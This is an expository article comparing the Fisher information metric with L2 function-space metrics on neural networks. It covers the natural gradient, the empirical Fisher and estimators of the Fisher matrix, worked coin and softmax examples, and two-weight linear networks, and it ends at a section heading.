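# Function-space geometry and the Fisher metric: two ways to measure a neural network

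## Distances between distributions and distances between functions

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, into an output. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how it does this, and training searches for weights that make the outputs fit the data. The weights are a poor guide to how much two networks differ, because networks with quite different weights can compute exactly the same function, and a small change to one weight can matter more than a large change to another. Researchers who study networks geometrically therefore compare what the networks compute, and they have two well-established ways to do this.

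The older way to measure a neural network comes from statistics. It treats the network as a family of probability distributions (a classifier, for instance, turns an image into a probability for "cat", another for "dog" and so on) and measures how easily one could use data to tell two distributions apart. It uses the Fisher metric, and the field built around that metric is information geometry. The other way treats a network as a plain function, one point in a much larger space of functions, without using probabilities. The distance between two networks is then the typical gap between their outputs.

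In geometry, a metric is a rule that assigns a length to every small step away from a point. The rule can vary from place to place, just as a centimetre on a world map represents different distances at the equator and near the pole. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

### Families of distributions and the Fisher metric

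A parametric family is a set of probability distributions in which each member is specified by one or more numbers, written θ. For a coin flip, θ is the chance of heads, and for a bell curve, it is the mean and the width.

The score of an outcome x is the gradient of log p(x; θ) with respect to θ. It measures how quickly the log-probability of x changes as each parameter changes. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, heads has score 1/θ and tails has score −1/(1−θ). The average score is always zero because the probabilities sum to one for every θ. For the coin, the average is θ · (1/θ) − (1−θ) · 1/(1−θ) = 0.

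Multiplying the scores together before averaging leaves something useful. Write s for the column of scores, sᵀ for the same numbers laid out as a row, and E for the average over outcomes that follow p(x; θ) itself. The Fisher metric is the matrix

F(θ) = E[ s sᵀ ]

and a small turn δ of the dials has squared length δᵀF(θ)δ. The coin has one dial, so F is a single number, θ/θ² + (1−θ)/(1−θ)², which simplifies to 1/(θ(1−θ)).

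The reason to regard this as a squared length lies in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how badly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = E[ log p(x) − log q(x) ], averaging over outcomes from p.

Grosse (2021), in *Chapter 3*, of his course notes on neural network training, glosses it as the number of bits a coder wastes by encoding data from p with a code built for q. Now let q be a near neighbour of p, with the dials at θ + δ, and expand its log-probability to second order:

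log p(x; θ+δ) ≈ log p(x; θ) + sᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtract this from log p(x; θ) and average. The first-order term disappears, because the mean score is zero, and −½ δᵀE[H]δ remains. One more step identifies E[H]. Differentiate the equation "mean score = 0" with respect to θ. The derivative acts once on the probabilities, which contributes E[s sᵀ], and once on the scores, which contributes E[H], and the total must still be zero. So E[H] = −F, and

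KL(p at θ ‖ p at θ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀF(θ)δ.

The Fisher length of a tiny step is therefore the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) states. Frank Nielsen's survey *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018) covers the f-divergences, a class that includes Kullback–Leibler and the squared Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities. For small steps, every smooth f-divergence yields the same matrix up to a constant factor.

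For longer moves the divergence and the metric part company. Divergence depends on the direction of travel and can violate the triangle inequality. The length of the shortest path under the Fisher metric, which statisticians call the Fisher–Rao distance, is a true distance. With a single dial there is only one path, and its length is the integral of √F. For a coin that moves from chance a to chance b, Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, give the result as 2|arcsin√a − arcsin√b|. Here are two moves of equal size on the dial:

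| Chance of heads | Plain difference | Fisher length | Half the squared Fisher length | KL, old to new | KL, new to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0203 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 |
| 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.113 | 0.169 | 0.081 |

The second-order expansion is nearly exact near the middle. Near the edge, F rises from about 10 at 0.89 to about 101 at 0.99, and the two divergences differ by a factor of two.

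The extra length near the edge reflects how much easier it is to detect a shift there. After n tosses, an unbiased estimate of θ has a standard error of at least √(θ(1−θ)/n), which equals 1/√(nF) (the Cramér–Rao bound). With 100 tosses, this bound is 0.05 for a fair coin and 0.01 for a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, so a shift of 0.10 is hard to spot for the fair coin and easy to spot for the other. Multiplying Fisher length by √n gives the length of a move in these standard errors, which for 100 tosses is about 2 for the first move and about 4.8 for the second.

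If we plot each coin at the point (2√θ, 2√(1−θ)), all possible coins lie on a quarter of a circle of radius 2, and Fisher length is ordinary arc length. The whole family of coins, from certain tails to certain heads, therefore has length π, even though the divergence from a fair coin to a two-headed one is infinite. Miyamoto and colleagues prove that the same mapping puts distributions over any finite list of outcomes on part of a sphere.

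### Chentsov's theorem and what it leaves open

One reason not to use the plain difference of probabilities is that it depends on irrelevant details of how outcomes are recorded. Suppose that whoever records the toss also flips a second, fair coin after every head and writes down "heads-A" or "heads-B". The second flip carries no information about θ. If θ rises by δ, the squared Euclidean change in the probabilities is δ² + δ² = 2δ² on the original record, but (δ/2)² + (δ/2)² + δ² = 1.5δ² on the longer one.

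The Fisher metric divides each squared change in probability by the probability of the outcome and sums the results. For the original record, this gives δ²/θ + δ²/(1−θ). For the longer record, heads-A and heads-B each contribute (δ/2)²/(θ/2) = δ²/(2θ), so together they contribute δ²/θ, the same as heads in the original record.

A summary of the data is called a sufficient statistic if it discards only detail that carries no information about the model's parameters. Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to an overall constant, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric (a metric that comes from an inner product at every point) that all sufficient statistics leave unchanged. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates an equivalent version, which requires only that summarising the data never increases lengths.

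*Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) sets out the assumptions behind different versions of the theorem. Chentsov's original covers models with finitely many possible outcomes and requires one rule that works on all such models at once. Later versions cover continuous data but need other strong conditions. One demands invariance under every sufficient statistic, including discontinuous ones. Another applies to the space of all smooth, positive densities on a compact manifold of dimension two or more. Dowty objects that both leave open the possibility of a different natural metric on an individual model, one that does not extend to the vast collections those theorems consider. His own version closes part of this gap for exponential families, a class that includes coin flips and bell curves. It needs only the model, its repeated independent observations and its standard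 summary statistics, and the proof uses the central limit theorem.

None of these versions determines a metric on functions that have no associated probabilities. The theorem's condition concerns splitting or merging outcomes. A function that returns 21.4 as tomorrow's temperature has no outcomes to split or merge, so the condition rules out no metrics.

When a network doesn't output probabilities, an analyst can supply them and then apply the Fisher metric. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) describes the usual construction, which feeds the network's output into a fixed output distribution, such as a bell curve centred on the prediction. If the user has only a loss function L, a density proportional to exp(−L) will often work. The resulting metric depends on the distribution the analyst chooses. For example, a network that predicts both a temperature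 and a pressure needs a noise level for each, and those two levels determine how much an error of one degree counts relative to an error of one pascal. Chentsov's theorem determines the metric only after the analyst has chosen the noise distribution. Grosse warns against automatically preferring the Fisher metric, and thinks there are decent arguments for using plain Euclidean distance on a classifier's raw outputs.

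Harold Hotelling proposed the Fisher matrix as a Riemannian metric in a handwritten note in 1929. C. R. Rao independently had the same idea in 1945. *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) credits Rao's paper with introducing statisticians to the metric and its shortest-path distance, and with opening up the field. Shun-ichi Amari developed information geometry further and, in 1998, based a training method on the metric.

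### The network as a map from weights to functions

The second construction starts from functions instead of distributions over outputs. A network with weights w maps an input x to an output f(x, w). For fixed w, this defines a function of x, and the parametrization map sends w to that function. An architecture's function set is the set of all functions it can compute as w varies.

Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, call this set the neuromanifold. Sun (2025; ICLR 2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, uses the same name for the space of weights with the Fisher metric on it. These are different objects, because many settings of the weights can give the same function. The term "function set" avoids the ambiguity. It also doesn't imply that the set is a smooth manifold, which Marchetti and colleagues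 stress it often is not.

The weight settings that compute the same function form that function's fiber. A fiber is rarely a single point, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function. If a hidden layer has ten distinct neurons, such swaps alone give a typical fiber at least 10! = 3,628,800 settings.

Distance between functions requires one more ingredient, a distribution of inputs. The usual choice is the L2 distance, the root of the mean squared difference in output:

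d(f, g)² = E[ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ], averaging over inputs x.

Two functions that differ only on inputs that never occur are at distance zero. This happens easily with a finite list of inputs, because two curves can agree at every listed point and still differ elsewhere.

A toy network illustrates the dependence. It has one input x, one weight w, and one neuron that turns u = wx into u + u², so it computes wx + w²x². A natural larger space is the set of all functions c₁x + c₂x², a plane with coordinates (c₁, c₂). The function set is the parabola c₂ = c₁² in that plane.

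Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1, equally often. If two functions differ by d₁ in the first coefficient and d₂ in the second, their squared L2 distance is d₁² + d₂², the square of the ordinary distance between their coefficients plotted on a page. With inputs −2 and 2, it becomes 4d₁² + 16d₂², as if the page were stretched twofold horizontally and fourfold vertically.

That stretch changes which function is closest to the target. Suppose the target is 0.3x², which lies off the parabola. With inputs ±1, the squared distance from the network to the target is w² + (w² − 0.3)², which is smallest at w = 0, where the network is the zero function. With inputs ±2, the squared distance is 4w² + 16(w² − 0.3)², which is smallest at both w ≈ 0.42 and w ≈ −0.42.

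### Three separate questions about the function set

It is easy to run together three questions here, and the parabola helps to keep them apart.

Someone who could only measure lengths along the parabola could not distinguish it from a straight line, because both are unbroken and infinitely long in both directions. More elaborate function sets have more than one dimension, and some have corners or crossings.

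The function 0.3x² can have two nearest functions in the set because the parabola bends in the larger space. If the set were a straight line, there would only ever be one. We could not predict this from measurements along the curve, because they don't capture how the set sits in the larger space.

The way weights map onto the set also matters. In the toy network, each function has exactly one weight, and changing that weight always has a first-order effect on the function. If we instead set w = u³ and train u, the functions still form the same parabola, but at u = 0 a small change in u has no first-order effect on the output, because the derivative of u³ there is zero. Gradient descent that starts at u = 0 never leaves, even for a target such as x, where a slightly larger w would reduce the loss. Marchetti and colleagues discuss such spurious critical points, which the map alone creates.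 At these points, the loss has zero gradient in the weights although the function could still improve.

Marchetti and colleagues contend that information geometry, which relies on smooth Riemannian methods, misses fundamental aspects of networks, especially singular points, and that algebraic geometry handles them better. Their argument has some merit, but the contrast is partly a matter of habit. A family of distributions also sits inside a larger space, the space of all distributions, and statisticians have long studied how the family curves within it. Marchetti and colleagues themselves note that singular learning theory, which studies these singular points, grew out of information geometry.

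### One formula for both metrics

Both constructions lead to a ruler on the weights, and the two rulers share a form. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. A small change δ in the weights moves the outputs on input x by J(x)δ, to first order. Let a matrix M(x) set how heavily each direction of output change counts. The squared size of the change on that input is (Jδ)ᵀM(Jδ), and the average over inputs is δᵀGδ with

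G(w) = E[ J(x)ᵀ M(x) J(x) ].

Geometers call G a pullback because it measures a small step in the weights by the size of the resulting change in the outputs. Grosse derives it by expanding a dissimilarity between outputs to second order. He notes that the network's second derivatives drop out exactly, because they are multiplied by the slope of the dissimilarity, which is zero where the two outputs coincide.

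For the L2 metric, M is the identity matrix. The toy network has J = x + 2wx², so G is 1 + 4w² with inputs ±1 and 4 + 64w² with inputs ±2. At w = 1, a small change δ in the weight has squared length 5δ² with inputs ±1 and 68δ² with inputs ±2.

The Fisher metric takes one line more. By the chain rule, the gradient of a log-probability with respect to the weights is Jᵀ times its gradient with respect to the outputs. Put this into the definition E[s sᵀ], and the factors of J move outside the average over outcomes:

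F(w) = E[ J(x)ᵀ F_out(x) J(x) ],

where F_out is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, with the network's outputs as its dials. So M = F_out. (Sun writes a sum over inputs where Grosse writes an average, a difference of scale only.) If a network's single output is itself the chance of heads, M is the coin's 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is 4 at an even chance and about 101 at 0.99. The L2 metric uses 1 in both places. Regression networks and ordinary classifiers have their own versions of M, but the Jacobian is the same under either ruler.

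F(w) averages over both inputs and outcomes. The inputs come from the data, and the Fisher metric depends on their distribution just as the L2 metric does. Martens notes that the true distribution is often unavailable in practice, so the training inputs are used instead. The outcomes come from the network's own predicted probabilities. Martens and Grosse both warn against replacing them with the labels in the training set, which produces a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher", with less useful properties.

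The word "metric" is also not strictly correct. Sun remarks that a strict pullback needs a Jacobian with full column rank everywhere, and deep networks typically lack one, so some changes to the weights have length zero.

### The natural gradient

The direction of steepest descent depends on how we measure distance between weights. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let the matrix G define the squared length δᵀGδ of a step δ. To lower the loss while keeping the step short, we minimise gᵀδ + (λ/2) δᵀGδ, where a larger λ gives a shorter step. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −(1/λ) G⁻¹g. The vector G⁻¹g is the natural gradient. If G is the identity matrix, so that every weight counts equally, it reduces to the ordinary gradient.

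Amari proposed natural gradient descent with the Fisher metric, but the method works with any pullback metric. *Natural Riemannian gradient for learning functional tensor networks* (2026) starts from a metric on functions and recovers Amari's version in the statistical case. *Gauss-Newton drifting extends natural gradient descent* (2026) uses the flat L2 metric, which doesn't require a likelihood.

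Grosse illustrates what the correction achieves with a linear model that multiplies a time in minutes by a weight w₁. Suppose that on some training example the loss has slope 2 in that weight, so gradient descent with learning rate 0.01 lowers the weight by 0.02. If the time is recorded in seconds instead, the inputs are 60 times larger, the equivalent weight is 60 times smaller, and the slope is 60 times larger, so gradient descent lowers the new weight by 1.2. That is a change of 72 in the old units, or 3,600 times the original step. The natural gradient avoids this problem because the Jacobian also grows 60-fold, which makes G 3,600 times larger, and dividing by G cancels the difference exactly.

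Where G has no inverse, practitioners use a pseudo-inverse, which acts as an inverse on the directions that change the output. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (van Oostrum, Müller and Ay, 2022) shows that the resulting step moves the function along the direction of steepest change in the larger space, projected onto the directions that the weights can produce. So the change in the function is the same under any smooth relabelling of the weights that has a smooth inverse.

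That last condition matters. Van Oostrum and colleagues consider a curve that crosses itself, so that two weight settings compute the same function but move it in different directions. The natural gradient at that function then depends on which of the two settings the network has. The relabelling u³ has an inverse that is not smooth at zero. At u = 0, there are no directions to project onto, so the natural gradient is also zero.

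Slightly away from zero, the natural gradient helps a great deal in theory, but a finite step can overshoot badly. At u = 0.1, the derivative of w = u³ is 0.03. An ordinary gradient step in u therefore changes w by only 0.03² = 0.0009 times as much as a gradient step taken directly in w, so training is very slow. The natural gradient removes this factor and, to first order, produces the same change in w as the direct step. If that change is 0.1, u must move by 0.1/0.03 ≈ 3.3. This takes u to about 3.4 and w to about 40, instead of the intended 0.101.

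Martens makes the general point that the method finds a direction in the space of distributions, translates it back to the weights, and then takes a step of finite size, so the geometric interpretation and the invariance hold only for very small steps. He also objects that the geometry gives no obvious reason why a natural gradient step should reduce the loss more than an ordinary one. He prefers to treat the Fisher matrix as an approximation to the curvature of the loss, which does give a reason. This view also suggests fixing the leap to 40 with damping, the standard method in optimisation for limiting steps that go beyond the range where the approximation holds.

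## A regression network and a classifier with the same weights

The same network can be a regression network if its final number predicts tomorrow's temperature, or a classifier if that number determines the probability of rain. The weights and the Jacobian J are identical in both versions, so their Fisher metrics can differ only through M, the matrix in the pullback E[JᵀMJ] that sets how much each change in the output counts.

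### Regression with a fixed noise level

Suppose the model treats the observed temperature y as a draw from a bell curve centred on the output f, with a fixed variance σ². Apart from a constant, log p(y) is −(y − f)²/(2σ²), so the score with respect to f is (y − f)/σ². Under the model, (y − f)² averages σ². The average squared score is therefore σ²/σ⁴, and

M = 1/σ².

The L2 metric has M = 1, so the Fisher matrix is the L2 pullback divided by σ², and the two geometries agree up to scale. The toy network wx + w²x² had an L2 pullback of 5 at w = 1 with inputs ±1, so with a noise level σ of 0.5, its Fisher metric there is 5/0.25 = 20. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions with means f and g and the same variance σ² is (f − g)²/(2σ²), so the link between divergence and L2 distance is exact even for large moves.

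If the loss is −log p(y), the gradient is proportional to 1/σ² and the inverse of the Fisher matrix is proportional to σ², so σ² cancels and the natural gradient is the same at every noise level.

In *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019) found a similar link for the length that the Fisher matrix assigns to the weight vector. Suppose a network has L hidden layers and no constant terms, and its neurons pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying every weight by a positive number c then multiplies the output by c to the power L+1. The derivative of the output with respect to c at c = 1 is therefore (L+1)f. By the chain rule it is also Jw, so the squared Fisher length of w is (L+1)²E[f²]/σ². Up to a constant factor, this is the squared L2 distance from the network's function to the zero function.

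### A noise level that the network predicts

The agreement ends when the network predicts σ as well as the mean μ. Write t = (y − μ)/σ. The score is t/σ for μ and (t² − 1)/σ for σ. For a standard bell curve, t² averages 1, t⁴ averages 3 and odd powers average zero, so the average squared scores are 1/σ² and (3 − 2 + 1)/σ², and the cross term vanishes:

M = diag(1/σ², 2/σ²).

M now varies from one input to the next. Suppose a change in the weights raises the predicted temperature by 0.1 degrees on two days, the first with a predicted σ of 0.5 and the second with a σ of 5. The distance between means is 0.1 on both days, but the Fisher length is 0.2 on the first day and 0.02 on the second. If a change in the weights instead raises σ from 5 to 5.5 without changing the mean, the distance between means is zero, while the Fisher length is about 0.13.

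Including σ among the outputs that the L2 metric compares only partly solves the problem, because the L2 length then depends on whether the network outputs σ or log σ. Many networks output log σ to keep σ positive. A rise in σ from 0.5 to 0.55 and a rise from 5 to 5.5 are the same size in log σ, but differ tenfold in σ. The Fisher length is the same whichever output the network uses.

The extra output also changes long distances. If σ is fixed, two bell curves whose means are 10σ apart have a Fisher–Rao distance of 10. If σ can vary, the shortest path widens the curve and then narrows it again, and the distance falls to about 5.6. So the Fisher distance between two distributions depends on which other distributions the family contains.

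### The softmax matrix

A classifier with C classes computes C numbers z₁, …, z_C, called logits, and the softmax rule turns them into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For a label y, log p_y is z_y − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is 1 − pᵢ if i is the label and −pᵢ otherwise. The average square of this score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)² + (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ², which simplifies to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average product for two different classes is −pᵢpⱼ. Together these give

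M = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rows of M are (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) and (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09). Each row sums to zero because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Sun shows that these uniform changes are the only ones with zero Fisher length if every class has a positive probability. The squared Fisher length of a logit change v is Σpᵢvᵢ² − (Σpᵢvᵢ)², which is the variance of v when the class is drawn from p.

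Both 1/σ² and diag(p) − ppᵀ are also second derivatives of the usual training losses with respect to the outputs, and neither contains the label. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) uses this to show that the Fisher matrix equals the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the weights. Unlabelled inputs are therefore enough to compute the matrix, as *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out.

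### Three lengths for one change of logit

With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters. Call it z. Then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), M is the single number p(1 − p), and the slope of p with respect to z is also p(1 − p). A small change δ in z therefore has three squared lengths, each a multiple of δ²:

| Probability p | Logit z | Distance between logits | Fisher | Distance between probabilities |
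|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the Fisher weight falls by a factor of about 25 and the weight for probabilities falls by a factor of about 640. The Fisher weight is always the geometric mean of the other two weights.

This is consistent with the coin example, where Fisher length grew near certainty, because the coordinate there was p. A change dp has squared length dp²/(p(1 − p)). A change δ in the logit gives dp = p(1 − p)δ, and substituting this gives p(1 − p)δ², the same squared length. Near certainty, a fixed change in the logit barely changes the probability, so a fixed change in the probability requires a large change in the logit.

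The choice of distance measure matters most for classifiers that keep growing more confident. The distance from p = 0.99 to complete certainty is 0.01 in probability, about 0.20 in Fisher length and infinite in logits.

The choice of metric can also change which of two updates counts as larger. Suppose update A moves the logit by 0.03 on an image where the network is undecided (p = 0.5), and update B moves it by 0.10 on an image where p = 0.99. In units of 0.0001, the squared logit distances are 9 for A and 100 for B, but the squared Fisher lengths are 2.25 and 0.99, so A is larger under the Fisher metric. A is also larger by squared change in probability, which is 0.56 for A and 0.01 for B. If confident images are 19 times as common as undecided ones, however, B contributes 18.8 to the Fisher average for every 2.25 from A, so B counts as larger again.

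"Function-space distance" is therefore incomplete until we specify which output and which inputs we mean. There is no general reason to prefer one output. The Fisher metric suits someone who cares about the current predicted probabilities. But when a network is confidently wrong, a change in the logits that barely alters those probabilities may be important progress towards correcting the prediction. Grosse, who sees a case for measuring distances between logits, wrote in 2021 that no one had compared the two metrics directly, and suggested trying both.

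### Estimating the Fisher matrix

An exact calculation needs the gradient of log p(y | x) for every input and every possible class, with each gradient's outer product weighted by p(y | x). Each gradient takes one backward pass, so Sun needed 819,200 backward passes to get exact values for 8,192 images in 100 classes. The full matrix is also too large to store, since a network with a million weights has a matrix with a trillion entries. Many applications keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight.

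A method that needs less computation draws one label per input from the network's own predicted probabilities. Grosse gives a version that works for any M. It draws a random output vector whose covariance is M, sends it backwards through the network, and averages the squares of the results. For L2 distance on the outputs, the random vector is plain noise with variance 1. For the Fisher metric of a classifier, it is the predicted probabilities minus a sampled label.

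The average over many draws is correct, but single draws can be very noisy. In the two-class case with p = 0.99, the squared score for the logit is 0.0001 in 99 draws out of 100 and 0.98 in the remaining one. The true value is 0.0099, and the standard deviation of a single draw is almost ten times that.

### The empirical Fisher

The "empirical Fisher" uses the training labels instead of sampled ones. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) calls it the most common version in practice. The name is ambiguous because statisticians often use it for the matrix with observed inputs and model-generated labels, which machine-learning researchers simply call the Fisher.

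In regression with σ = 1, the Fisher matrix sums JᵀJ over the examples, while the empirical Fisher sums r²JᵀJ, where r is the prediction error. The empirical Fisher therefore gives an example with an error of 0.1 a weight of 0.01, and one with an error of 10 a weight of 100. In the two-class case with p = 0.99, the empirical weight is 99 times smaller than the Fisher weight if the label agrees with the prediction and 99 times larger if it doesn't.

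As a network's training errors shrink to zero, the Fisher matrix therefore approaches the true curvature of the loss, but the empirical Fisher approaches zero (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*).

The empirical Fisher is usually defended on the grounds that it agrees with the Fisher near a good solution. If labels match the prediction 99% of the time, the average empirical weight is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.98, which is the correct 0.0099. This agreement requires a model that can represent the true probabilities and enough data, relative to its capacity, to find them. Kunstner and colleagues doubt that large networks meet both conditions, since such networks can fit nearly every training label. High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly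 wrong for misspecified models with at least 85% accuracy but close to the Fisher for a correctly specified one with 73%.

*Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion classification from recordings of brain activity, reports a more favourable case, in which the empirical Fisher came close to the true Fisher with about 500 samples.

When the parameters are far from a solution, errors in the empirical Fisher can change the direction of training. Kunstner and colleagues compared it with the true Fisher on small linear problems. On Boston house prices, the empirical Fisher's update sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. On a breast cancer classification task, its direction was good but its step sizes were poor, and on a third dataset it worked well. *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) identifies one cause of the distortion. The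 update's component along each example's gradient is inversely proportional to the length of that gradient, so it is largest for the examples the model already fits best.

Yet methods built on the empirical Fisher often succeed. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that they may work for a different reason, which is that the matrix reflects how much gradients vary between examples, so dividing by it can damp the noisiest directions. That may help an optimiser, but it doesn't make the matrix a measure of distance between networks.

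Saving computation is a weak reason to use the true labels, because a sampled label requires the same computation. Convenience may better explain the choice. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) builds an estimate from the running totals of squared gradients that some optimisers already keep. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) reports that popular libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, because standard software provides only the sum. Gradients of opposite sign then cancel, which makes the approximation even cruder.

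### Sun's bounds and random estimator

One of Sun's two ways to avoid true labels is to bound the softmax matrix M above and below by simpler matrices. The upper bound, diag(p), replaces the variance of a logit change with its mean square. The lower bound keeps only the part of M along the direction in which M is largest. Both bounds carry over to the weights through the Jacobian. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the upper bound differs from M by 0.96 and the lower bound by 0.01, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. As predictions approach certainty, the lower bound's error tends to zero, but the upper bound's generally does not.

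The other is a random estimate. For every input and class, the method draws a random sign ξ, +1 or −1, and forms the sum

h = Σ √p(y | x) · log p(y | x) · ξ,

over all inputs x in a batch and all classes y. It then takes the gradient of h with respect to the weights, treating the square roots as constants, and squares each entry. Products of terms with different signs average to zero, which leaves exactly the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The cost is one extra backward pass per batch, however many classes there are. Sun proves that the standard deviation of each diagonal entry is at most √2 times its true value.

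For one input with p = 0.99, Sun's estimate for the logit is either 0.0079 or 0.0119, both close to the true 0.0099. A sampled label would give 0.0001 or 0.98. At p = 0.5, the sampled label gives the correct 0.25 every time, while Sun's estimate is either 0 or 0.5. Sun's estimate has the advantage of a guaranteed limit on its relative error, but it is not always more accurate.

Sun tested the estimators on six tasks, each with 128 batches of 64 inputs. The table shows the average relative error of the diagonal entries, so 0.18 means an average error of 18%.

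| Task | Classes | Empirical Fisher | Random estimate | Estimate from the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 3 | 53.9 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Images, ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Images, EfficientNet-B0 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Spoken commands | 12 | 56.8 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

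The random estimate ran within about 7% of the empirical Fisher's speed and was more accurate on every task. The lower bound was most accurate on film reviews and sentence pairs, where the networks had already been trained on the task, and least accurate on images, where the final layer was still random. With 100 equally likely classes, M has 99 equally important directions and the bound keeps only one, so an error near 0.97 is unsurprising.

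The two errors above 50 need some caution, because a few weights with tiny true values can have enormous relative errors and dominate the average. Sun also left sampled labels out of the comparison, saying they need a backward pass for every example. Kunstner and colleagues say sampled labels take as much computation as true labels, so the table doesn't show whether the random estimate is the best option that needs little computation.

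Sun's experiments measure the matrix at fixed weights and don't test whether better estimates improve training. The natural gradient also needs the matrix's inverse, but each random draw produces a full matrix of rank one, which can't be inverted because it assigns zero length to every direction perpendicular to a single vector. An optimiser would therefore have to average many draws. Sun suggests a running average over training steps, which assumes that the metric changes little between steps.

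## Linear networks with several layers

A linear network passes its input through several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. It can still compute only linear functions, but the extra layers change how it trains because its output depends on products of weights. This makes linear networks the simplest setting for separating the effects of the function set from those of the parametrization map.

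### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and computes f(x) = abx. The function depends only on the slope m = ab. Setting a = m and b = 1 gives any slope m, so the set of functions is a whole line. Suppose the target slope, the mean square of the inputs and the noise variance are all 1. Up to an additive constant, the loss is then ½(1 − m)², a parabola in m whose only flat point is its minimum at m = 1.

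The loss has an extra flat point in weight space, at a = b = 0. Its derivatives, −b(1 − m) with respect to a and −a(1 − m) with respect to b, are zero there as well as wherever m = 1. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) compares the loss at the origin, which is ½, with the loss at nearby points. At (ε, ε) the loss is ½(1 − ε²)², which is lower, and at (ε, −ε) it is ½(1 + ε²)², which is higher. The origin is therefore a saddle, a flat point with both uphill and downhill directions.

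The fiber of a nonzero slope m is the hyperbola ab = m, which has two separate branches. The fiber of slope zero is the two axes, which cross at the origin. At a = 0.5 and b = 0, the network computes the same zero function as at the origin, but the derivative of the loss with respect to b is −0.5, so training can proceed. The loss is therefore flat at the origin because of the weights there, not the function they compute.

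The Jacobian is (bx, ax), so the Fisher matrix F has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so F has rank one at most. A step along (b, a) has positive length, but a step along (a, −b) has length zero because it raises one weight and lowers the other by the same percentage, which leaves the product unchanged to first order. At the origin every entry of F is zero, so the rank falls to zero.

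### Gradient flow and natural gradient flow

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Here it moves a at speed b(1 − m) and b at speed a(1 − m). By the product rule, the slope m then moves at speed

b · b(1 − m) + a · a(1 − m) = (a² + b²)(1 − m).

For the natural gradient, write v for the column (b, a). Then F = vvᵀ, its pseudo-inverse is vvᵀ/(a² + b²)², and the gradient of the loss is −(1 − m)v. Multiplying these gives the weights a velocity of (1 − m)v/(a² + b²), and m moves at speed

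(b² + a²)(1 − m)/(a² + b²) = 1 − m

wherever the weights are not both zero. The factor a² + b² has gone, and the speed now depends only on the function. The difference is large when the weights start small:

| Starting weights a = b | Gradient flow, time to m = 0.5 | Gradient flow, time to m = 0.99 | Natural gradient flow, time to m = 0.5 | Natural gradient flow, time to m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
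| 0.1 | 2.30 | 4.60 | 0.68 | 4.60 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.90 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.21 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

Under gradient flow, each tenfold reduction in the starting weights adds about 2.3 units of waiting near the saddle. Nonlinear networks have similar plateaus.

The natural gradient doesn't remove the saddle at a = b = 0, however, because both it and the ordinary gradient are zero there. Lejay and colleagues show that gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. Natural gradient flow does too, because it follows the same path at a different speed. Weights that start at (0.1, −0.1) therefore stay on the line a = −b, which runs into the origin. Gradient flow slows down as it approaches the origin and never reaches it, while natural gradient flow gets there after about 0.01 units of time and stops.

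Finite steps can still overshoot, as in the earlier example with w = u³. If a = b = 0.01, a natural gradient step meant to raise m by 0.1 adds 5 to each weight and takes m to about 25.

### Which solution each flow finds

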